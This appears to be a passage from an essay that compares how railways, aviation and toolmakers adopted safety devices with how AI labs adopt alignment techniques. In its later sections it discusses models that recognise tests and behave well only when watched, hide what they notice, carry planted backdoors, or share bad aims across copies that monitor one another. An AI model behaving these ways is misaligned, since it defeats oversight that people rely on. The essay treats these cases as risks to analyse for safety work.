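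Suppose a lab worth $50 billion could spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard would save society an average of $500 million a year. But the lab can lose at most $50 billion, so the safeguard would save the lab an average of only $25 million a year, and the lab has no financial reason to buy it.

Insurance could correct this if the law required enough of it. With $300 billion of compulsory cover and premiums that matched the risk, the safeguard would cut the lab's premium by about $150 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the lab and to refuse cover if it lacked certain safeguards.

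Insurance can also make people careless, since somebody else pays for the damage. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Insurers in some industries have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter rules, but in others they have underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout expects insurers to be most useful for preventing catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, because the market does little to discourage those.

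Trout doubts that this will happen in AI without help from government. He prefers a legal duty to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally one that they own jointly. A lab could not simply use an insurer of its own. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he says it did not fund the research. His conclusion still suits insurers less than it might have, since he thinks a broad, shallow requirement would work worse. In his account, insurance is a way of enforcing a rule and depends on having one. The example also assumes that an insurer could price such a disaster.

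### Customers and staff

Large customers can demand safeguards as a condition of buying. In the most prominent AI case so far, the Pentagon instead demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The government also designated the company a supply chain risk, which, according to the essay on safety research, kept federal contractors from using its products. The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about an alignment technique, but other labs could see that they may lose a very large customer if they set limits.

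Business customers may be more helpful where their own interests are at stake, such as when a careless lab might leak their data. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. A government could change that by writing the same safeguards into every AI contract it awards, so that no bidder gained by leaving them out.

Employees have more influence than most outsiders because they know what a lab is doing and are hard to replace, but they need to be able to speak. The institute's reviewers rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

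The engineers who designed AWS kept one feature by luck. Their instructions ruled out a visual indicator in the cab, but they built one in anyway because they believed drivers needed a reminder after cancelling a warning. Soon after the Harrow crash, press photographers came to see the first engine with the new equipment. The indicator stood out in the pictures, and every paper mentioned it. Currey writes that it was then impossible to tell the press that the indicator should not have been there, and the railway later decided it was worth keeping.

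## Whether railways are a fair guide to AI labs

More than 40 years passed between the Great Western's first cab warnings and a national programme to fit a similar system. If railways were unusually slow to adopt train protection, it is a poor guide to how quickly AI labs will adopt alignment techniques. The adoption of three other safety devices gives a rough idea of the normal pace.

### An air brake, a cockpit alarm and a table saw

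George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, and American railroads soon began using it on passenger trains. The brake let the driver stop every carriage at once by changing the air pressure in a pipe running the length of the train. Freight trains kept hand brakes much longer, so brakemen had to walk along the roofs of moving cars to turn the brake wheels, and many fell to their deaths.

Congress required air brakes in 1893, with a deadline of 1898 that the Interstate Commerce Commission later extended to 1900. Freight trains were slow to get them mainly because railroads exchanged cars. A car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it, so a railroad gained little by equipping its own cars until the others did the same. Railroads also escaped much of the cost of accidents, because courts often held that a brakeman had accepted the risks of the job. The 1893 law removed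 that defence when a railroad used cars that broke the new rules.

The ground proximity warning system came into use much faster. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, and is meant for crews about to fly a working aircraft into a hillside without realising it. Aviation Week's *C. DONALD BATEMAN* dates the first one to 1969. A few airlines were installing it by the early 1970s.

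On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner without a ground proximity warning system descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. AOPA's *Enhanced ground proximity warning systems come of age* describes the crash as the latest in a long string of similar ones. The Federal Aviation Administration made the system compulsory before the end of the year, without waiting for the final accident report, which came out in November 1975, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

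The alarm needed nothing on the ground or in other aircraft, so an airline could fit it to one plane and benefit at once. NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* explains that the first version mostly looked straight down, so it could give too little warning of a steep mountain ahead. A version with a map of the world's terrain followed in 1996. Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* puts the rate of such crashes on scheduled airlines at 1.5 per million departures when Bateman began work and 0.15 by 2015, although better navigation probably helped too.

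The table saw that stops when it touches skin has had the opposite history. Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented it in 1999. The saw runs a weak electrical signal through its blade. When a finger touches the blade, it absorbs part of the signal. This triggers a spring that jams an aluminium block into the teeth, stopping the blade within about five thousandths of a second. In 2001 the federal regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2001), gave the invention an award and called it "available and feasible".

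Saw manufacturers would not license Gass's safety technology. Adler (2017) recounts in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass and his colleagues gave up after several years and began selling their own saws, under the name SawStop, in November 2004. The manufacturers also repeatedly voted against adding the technology to the industry's voluntary standard.

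Cost was one reason toolmakers didn't adopt SawStop's technology. SawStop wanted a royalty of 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if the technology spread widely, and some saws sold for only $100. Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013) also found evidence that companies feared lawsuits. If one saw could prevent amputations, people who lost fingers on other saws would have a much better case. In a 2002 memo, Bosch predicted "a new and significant liability concern".

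Gass and his colleagues asked the regulator, CPSC, for a mandatory standard in 2003. CPSC proposed one in 2017 and revised the proposal in 2023. Its *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The cheapest saws would more than double in price, to at least $400. CPSC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, so American manufacturers can still sell saws without the device. To require it, the agency would have to issue a new proposal.

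The agency's new leaders defended the withdrawal as preventing a monopoly. They had some grounds for this. SawStop got Bosch's rival saw barred from the United States in 2017, and *Statement of Commissioners Peter A Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) pointed out that SawStop was suing another competitor, Felder. But the rule would have accepted any design that passed the test, and Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that some of SawStop's patents have expired.

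| Device | Invented | First used | US mandate | Years from invention to mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brake | 1869 | About 1869, on passenger trains | 1893 | 24 |
| Ground proximity warning | 1969 | Early 1970s | 1974 | 5 |
| Positive train control | Development began in 1983 | Pilot projects before 2008 | 2008 | 25 |
| Skin-sensing table saw | 1999 | 2004 | None | 27 so far |

### What separates the fast case from the slow ones

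By these dates, train protection was not adopted unusually slowly. But four devices are a very small sample, and people tend to write histories of the devices that caused controversy.

Value for money doesn't explain the order. The regulator expected the saw rule's benefits to far exceed its costs, but the rule failed. Congress required positive train control (PTC) even though it cost about twenty times its estimated safety benefit.

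Whether an owner can benefit by acting alone seems to matter more. An airline could, but a freight railroad needed other companies to fit air brakes too. It also matters who suffers the loss. An airline that flies into a mountain loses an aircraft and probably some customers, while a saw manufacturer loses very little when a customer loses a finger, as long as courts blame the customer. That can be enough to prevent adoption, since a saw manufacturer willing to pay for the patents could have fitted the safety device without waiting for anyone else.

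Other explanations fit the same four cases. A plane crash can kill dozens of people at once, while saws injure people one at a time. American aviation also had a regulator that regularly issued orders.

Like airlines, AI labs can adopt most alignment techniques without anyone else's cooperation. But the worst losses would mostly fall on other people, as they do with saw manufacturers.

### How labs differ from railways

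Railway equipment lasts for decades, and fitting new devices to old trains is expensive. Table saws are also replaced slowly. By the industry's figures in 2013, Americans owned about 9.5 million and bought about 500,000 a year, so a rule that covered only new saws would have taken about 19 years to reach them all. AI labs replace their models within months and can build a technique into each new model from the start, which should make uptake much faster.

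Frequent model replacement also makes uptake less secure. A train fitted with TPWS in 2003 still has it, but a lab has to decide whether to use a technique again for each new model, often while rushing to release it. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. If a technique takes a year to evaluate and the lab replaces its model every six months, the results describe a model from two generations ago.

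Safeguards for AI are also cheaper to deploy because they are software. PTC was expensive because crews had to fit equipment to thousands of locomotives and tens of thousands of miles of track. A lab that has added a safeguard to its software can run it on every copy of a model for the price of the extra computing, which engineers can often reduce. But an engineer can also disable the safeguard by accident without anyone noticing, as happened with graders that could read the chain of thought.

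The American PTC law covered about 40 railroads, many of which had to wait for one another. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few decisions can cover most of the frontier. That should speed up the adoption of techniques the labs want, but it could slow the adoption of those they all dislike, because a few companies can more easily resist together. Members of one trade group, the Power Tool Institute, sold about 85% of American table saws, according to Salon. Several of them formed a joint venture to develop their own safety system, and by 2013 none had put it into a saw. Any method of spreading safety techniques is harder to apply to companies that publish their models' weights, since whoever downloads a model can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

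Railways and airlines also have investigators with legal powers and long records. When the TWA aircraft crashed, people could already see that it was part of a pattern. AI has nothing comparable yet. New York's oversight office is just starting up, and people are likely to dispute what caused an AI accident. This should delay any rule that would be prompted by accidents. But good records don't guarantee a rule, since the saw regulator had years of hospital data on tens of thousands of injuries.

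The hardest difference to weigh is the size of the possible loss. A train crash harms at most the people on the trains and nearby, whereas an AI system might cause harm with no clear upper limit. MIRI, a research institute best known for its warnings about AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) by a former ExxonMobil engineer. According to the engineer, well-run oil companies accept a risk of very roughly 1 in 10,000 per year that any one hazard will kill a single person. They demand much lower probabilities for accidents that could kill thousands, and don't begin an operation if they cannot show that it meets the standard.

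The engineer compares this with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would resign if the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million, a threshold more than 10,000 times lower. The comparison is rough because, as MIRI acknowledges, the survey covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and AI's benefits are left out.

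Larger potential losses make a good safeguard more valuable, which should encourage companies to adopt it. They may not speed up adoption in practice, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, and a disaster that leaves no chance to try again rules out learning by trial and error.

### When nobody can run the decisive test

Engineers could demonstrate automatic train protection (ATP) by driving a train towards a red signal and watching it stop. The same physics would apply to the next train. If that train was heavier, they could measure its brakes and recalculate its braking curve. Gass demonstrated his saw in much the same way, by pushing a hot dog into the blade. The regulator's test moves a probe towards the blade at one metre per second and allows a cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres.

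Unlike a railway, an AI lab often can't be sure that a safety technique will work where it is needed. It can see how an alignment technique performs on its present model, but the next model may be better at recognising tests or finding ways to misbehave. Alignment pretraining, for example, has worked on small models in multiple-choice tests, but a researcher at a frontier lab could reasonably doubt that it would do much for a far larger model working autonomously for hours. If the lab left the technique out because of that doubt, an outsider would be wrong to blame cost or indifference.

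The comparison with railways has a serious problem. British Rail knew what automatic train protection would do, so its refusal to buy the system shows how it weighed lives against money. When a lab doesn't adopt an alignment method, that may show only that its staff don't believe the method works.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) describes what engineers normally have that AI researchers lack. Steven Byrnes works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He previously spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm whose products had to work in extreme conditions. His colleagues there knew exactly what each product had to do and which temperatures, vibrations and loads it had to survive. They could also calculate its performance from the properties of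 its parts.

The engineers compared the many measurements from their tests with their calculations. If the two disagreed, the engineers had overlooked something, even if the product had passed. One team built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not try it there first, but they understood it well enough to predict correctly that it would work.

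Byrnes doesn't think anyone can do this for AGI yet. He imagines an AI that founds and runs an innovative company for years. Nobody could specify in advance what it should do each day, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Such systems would also have to behave well the first time they had a real opportunity to take power, without having been tested in that situation.

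Testing each model before building a slightly better one helps when the danger shows up early and grows, as it does with some alignment failures, such as cheating on tests. It doesn't help with a model that behaves well until misbehaving could succeed. Byrnes argues that if a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it doesn't help to set off one a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. That is a little too strong as an argument against small steps, because it overlooks the failures that do show up early.

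The argument is also about future systems, which Byrnes expects to work differently from today's language models. One reader replied that current models seem fairly easy to align and mostly don't try to do harm. Labs can already test some safeguards much as engineers tested ATP, for example by paying people to attack a classifier and counting how often it fails. The argument is much stronger for techniques meant to give a model good aims.

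### What would count as proof

A lab can treat tests without a failure like years without a disaster: after n independent tests, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. But a model that recognises a test may behave well only because of that. If it recognises a share r of the tests, only the others provide evidence, and the limit rises to about

3 / (n × (1 − r))

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the lab could conclude that the technique fails less than once in 10,000 times. If the model recognised nine in ten of these as tests, the lab could conclude only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and if the model recognised them all, the lab could conclude nothing from them. The lab also has to estimate what share of the tests the model recognised, which is difficult with a model that can hide what it notices.

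Researchers can improve on this by planting flaws. One team trains several models, gives some a hidden flaw such as a backdoor, and hands them all to a second team that doesn't know which ones are flawed. The second team applies the technique, and the first counts how many flaws were detected or removed and how many false alarms there were. However, a planted flaw may be easier to detect or remove than one that arises naturally.

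To judge whether a technique is likely to work on the next model, a team could try it on a series of increasingly capable models, writing down the expected result for each one before testing it. Several correct predictions in a row would be better evidence than one excellent result, though the next prediction could still be wrong.

The best evidence would be an explanation of why the technique works, provided the explanation also held for new models. The explanation proposed for inoculation prompting is a start, since it correctly predicted which prompts would protect best, but it doesn't account for the system prompts that still bring the bad behaviour back.

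Testing alone could never show that a risk was within Compton's limit of 3 in a million, because that would take a million trials without a failure, each with the world at stake. The Manhattan Project physicists could instead calculate the risk because they understood the physics.

### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

A lab does not need proof before it uses a technique, just as people buy smoke alarms without knowing whether they will have a fire. Suppose a technique costs c, has a probability p of working and would prevent harm worth B if it did. It may also have a probability q of backfiring and causing harm H. It is worth using if

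p × B > c + q × H

Suppose the technique costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if it worked. Even with a 5% chance of working, it would be worth $5 million. Doubt about whether a technique works is therefore a weak reason to leave it out if it is cheap and harmless, but a much better reason if it is expensive. If the technique also had a 10% chance of doing $60 million of harm, the expected harm would be $6 million, more than the expected benefit, and the lab would be right to leave it out.

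Some alignment techniques can backfire. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in ordinary work, from hidden ones, which they discover only when they need the equipment. MIRI's examples are a flat tyre and a flat spare. Training a model to pass tests for deception might make it honest, or it might make it better at deceiving, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one. A lab that refuses to penalise a model's chain of thought is declining a technique for this reason, and most researchers think the lab is right.

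Labs also have a motive to stay uncertain about whether a safety technique works. Saw manufacturers were safer in court when everyone believed that table saws were unavoidably dangerous, but SawStop's automatic blade brake ended that belief. A lab that proved a technique worked could likewise face harder questions about any model it had released without it. A lab's doubts are therefore easier to believe if it pays for full-scale trials, publishes the failures and states in advance what result would change its mind.

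### Doubts about older devices

Railway companies had doubts about train protection too. The early American devices sometimes indicated that it was safe to proceed when they should have held a train back. British Rail's cost estimate for ATP rose steeply, and nobody could check Railtrack's forecast for TPWS until the system had been running for years.

The air brake is an even closer parallel, because it worked on short trains and then failed on long ones. In trials near Burlington, Iowa, in 1886, engineers tried it on freight trains of about 50 cars. The change in air pressure took too long to reach the back, so the front cars slowed first and those behind ran into them violently. Westinghouse had redesigned the valve by the end of 1887, and the new brake worked. The railroads discovered the problem by trying the brake on full-length trains, and a frontier lab would discover in the same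 way whether a technique tested on small models still works on its larger ones.

The evidence about table saws was also mixed. The CPSC cited SawStop's records of more than 7,000 activations without a severe injury, although Salon had earlier reported that the company knew of two amputations. The manufacturers questioned the device's effectiveness. The CPSC assumed it was 90% effective, and found that the benefits would still substantially exceed the costs at 70%.

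It was hard to judge how well even a simple blade guard worked. A study of injuries in 2017 suggested that contact with the blade was about seven times as likely on saws with an old type of guard as on those with a new one. But the national number of injuries showed no clear fall between 2010 and 2021, while the new guards spread, and the regulator gave that trend more weight than the study.

Uncertainty about performance is normal, and companies have long used it as a reason to wait. This weakens the excuse for not trying a technique at all, but does little to show that alignment techniques will work. The disputes about brakes and saws could end once enough people had used the equipment. Experience may not settle whether an alignment technique works, because a capable model, unlike a freight train, might perform better when it is being watched.

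### Borrowing from older industries

People in AI safety have argued for years about how much they can learn from other fields. Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who in 2021 called the "wholesale rejection" of other professions' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had made. Achiam later proposed hundreds of pages of documentation setting out how a model should behave in different uses and how much error to allow.

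Byrnes thinks a longer document would not help with AGI. He argues that a clever system that obeyed only the letter of the rules would find loopholes however many rules there were, while one that obeyed their spirit would need only a single rule against doing bad things. He still regards careful engineering as the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time. But he complains that nobody yet knows how to apply it to AGI, and that AI companies mostly lack the ability, time and desire to do so.

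Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested starting smaller, by making a single response from a model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to making a car reliable on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 km/h. That would be useful, but nobody could infer from it how the car would behave at speed in cold rain.

Safety engineers are generally more hopeful. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on work with systems such as aircraft flight controls to consider how labs might develop their safety frameworks. Hendrycks's *Safety Engineering* recommends general lessons from aircraft and nuclear plants, especially about rare events with very large effects. *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, 2023) applies lessons from steam-age railway accidents to self-driving cars. One was the Clayton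 Tunnel crash of 1861, in which 23 people died after confusion over signals. Parsons, Rivett and Anderson accept that some accidents with self-driving cars are inevitable, which is tolerable only if society can survive them and learn from them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but not most of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start designing and keep it up to date until the equipment is scrapped. The AI versions mostly consist of an argument, made just before release, that tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, so passing tests is only part of the argument for its safety.

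If labs worked this way, they would have to consider alignment techniques much earlier. A developer might change the training text to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or reject a design whose reasoning people could not read. Feakins and colleagues make a good case for this, but they don't fully answer Byrnes. Engine designers know which decisions make an engine safer and roughly by how much, but nobody yet knows this for many decisions about training a model.

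Shlegeris, in *Is AI takeover like a nuclear meltdown?*, doubts that safety engineering is the best comparison. Safety engineering mostly deals with complicated systems whose parts people understand, and which fail when those parts interact in unexpected ways. An AI model has little structure that people designed. More importantly, Shlegeris is most concerned about models that would try to defeat the safety measures, which the parts of a chemical plant don't do.

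This objection is about how machines fail. It has less force against comparisons of how companies behave, because the boards of railways and AI labs face much the same choice when they must pay for a safeguard that mostly protects other people. But a lab's board also has to ask whether the safeguard would still work if something were trying to get past it, a question railway managers seldom had to consider.

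For that question, Shlegeris prefers to look at how companies guard against dishonest employees. Banks and software firms limit what staff can reach, record what they do and require a second person to approve unusual actions. Some of these measures carry over to AI better than others. A randomly chosen colleague makes a good reviewer because it is very unlikely that 90% of a company's employees are spies, but all the copies of a model might share the same bad aims, so a second copy may not be a reliable check on the first. Shlegeris also sees a weakness in the field as a guide, because its specialists have no systematic way to tell whether their precautions are sufficient and rely mostly on checklists, common sense and occasional staged attacks.
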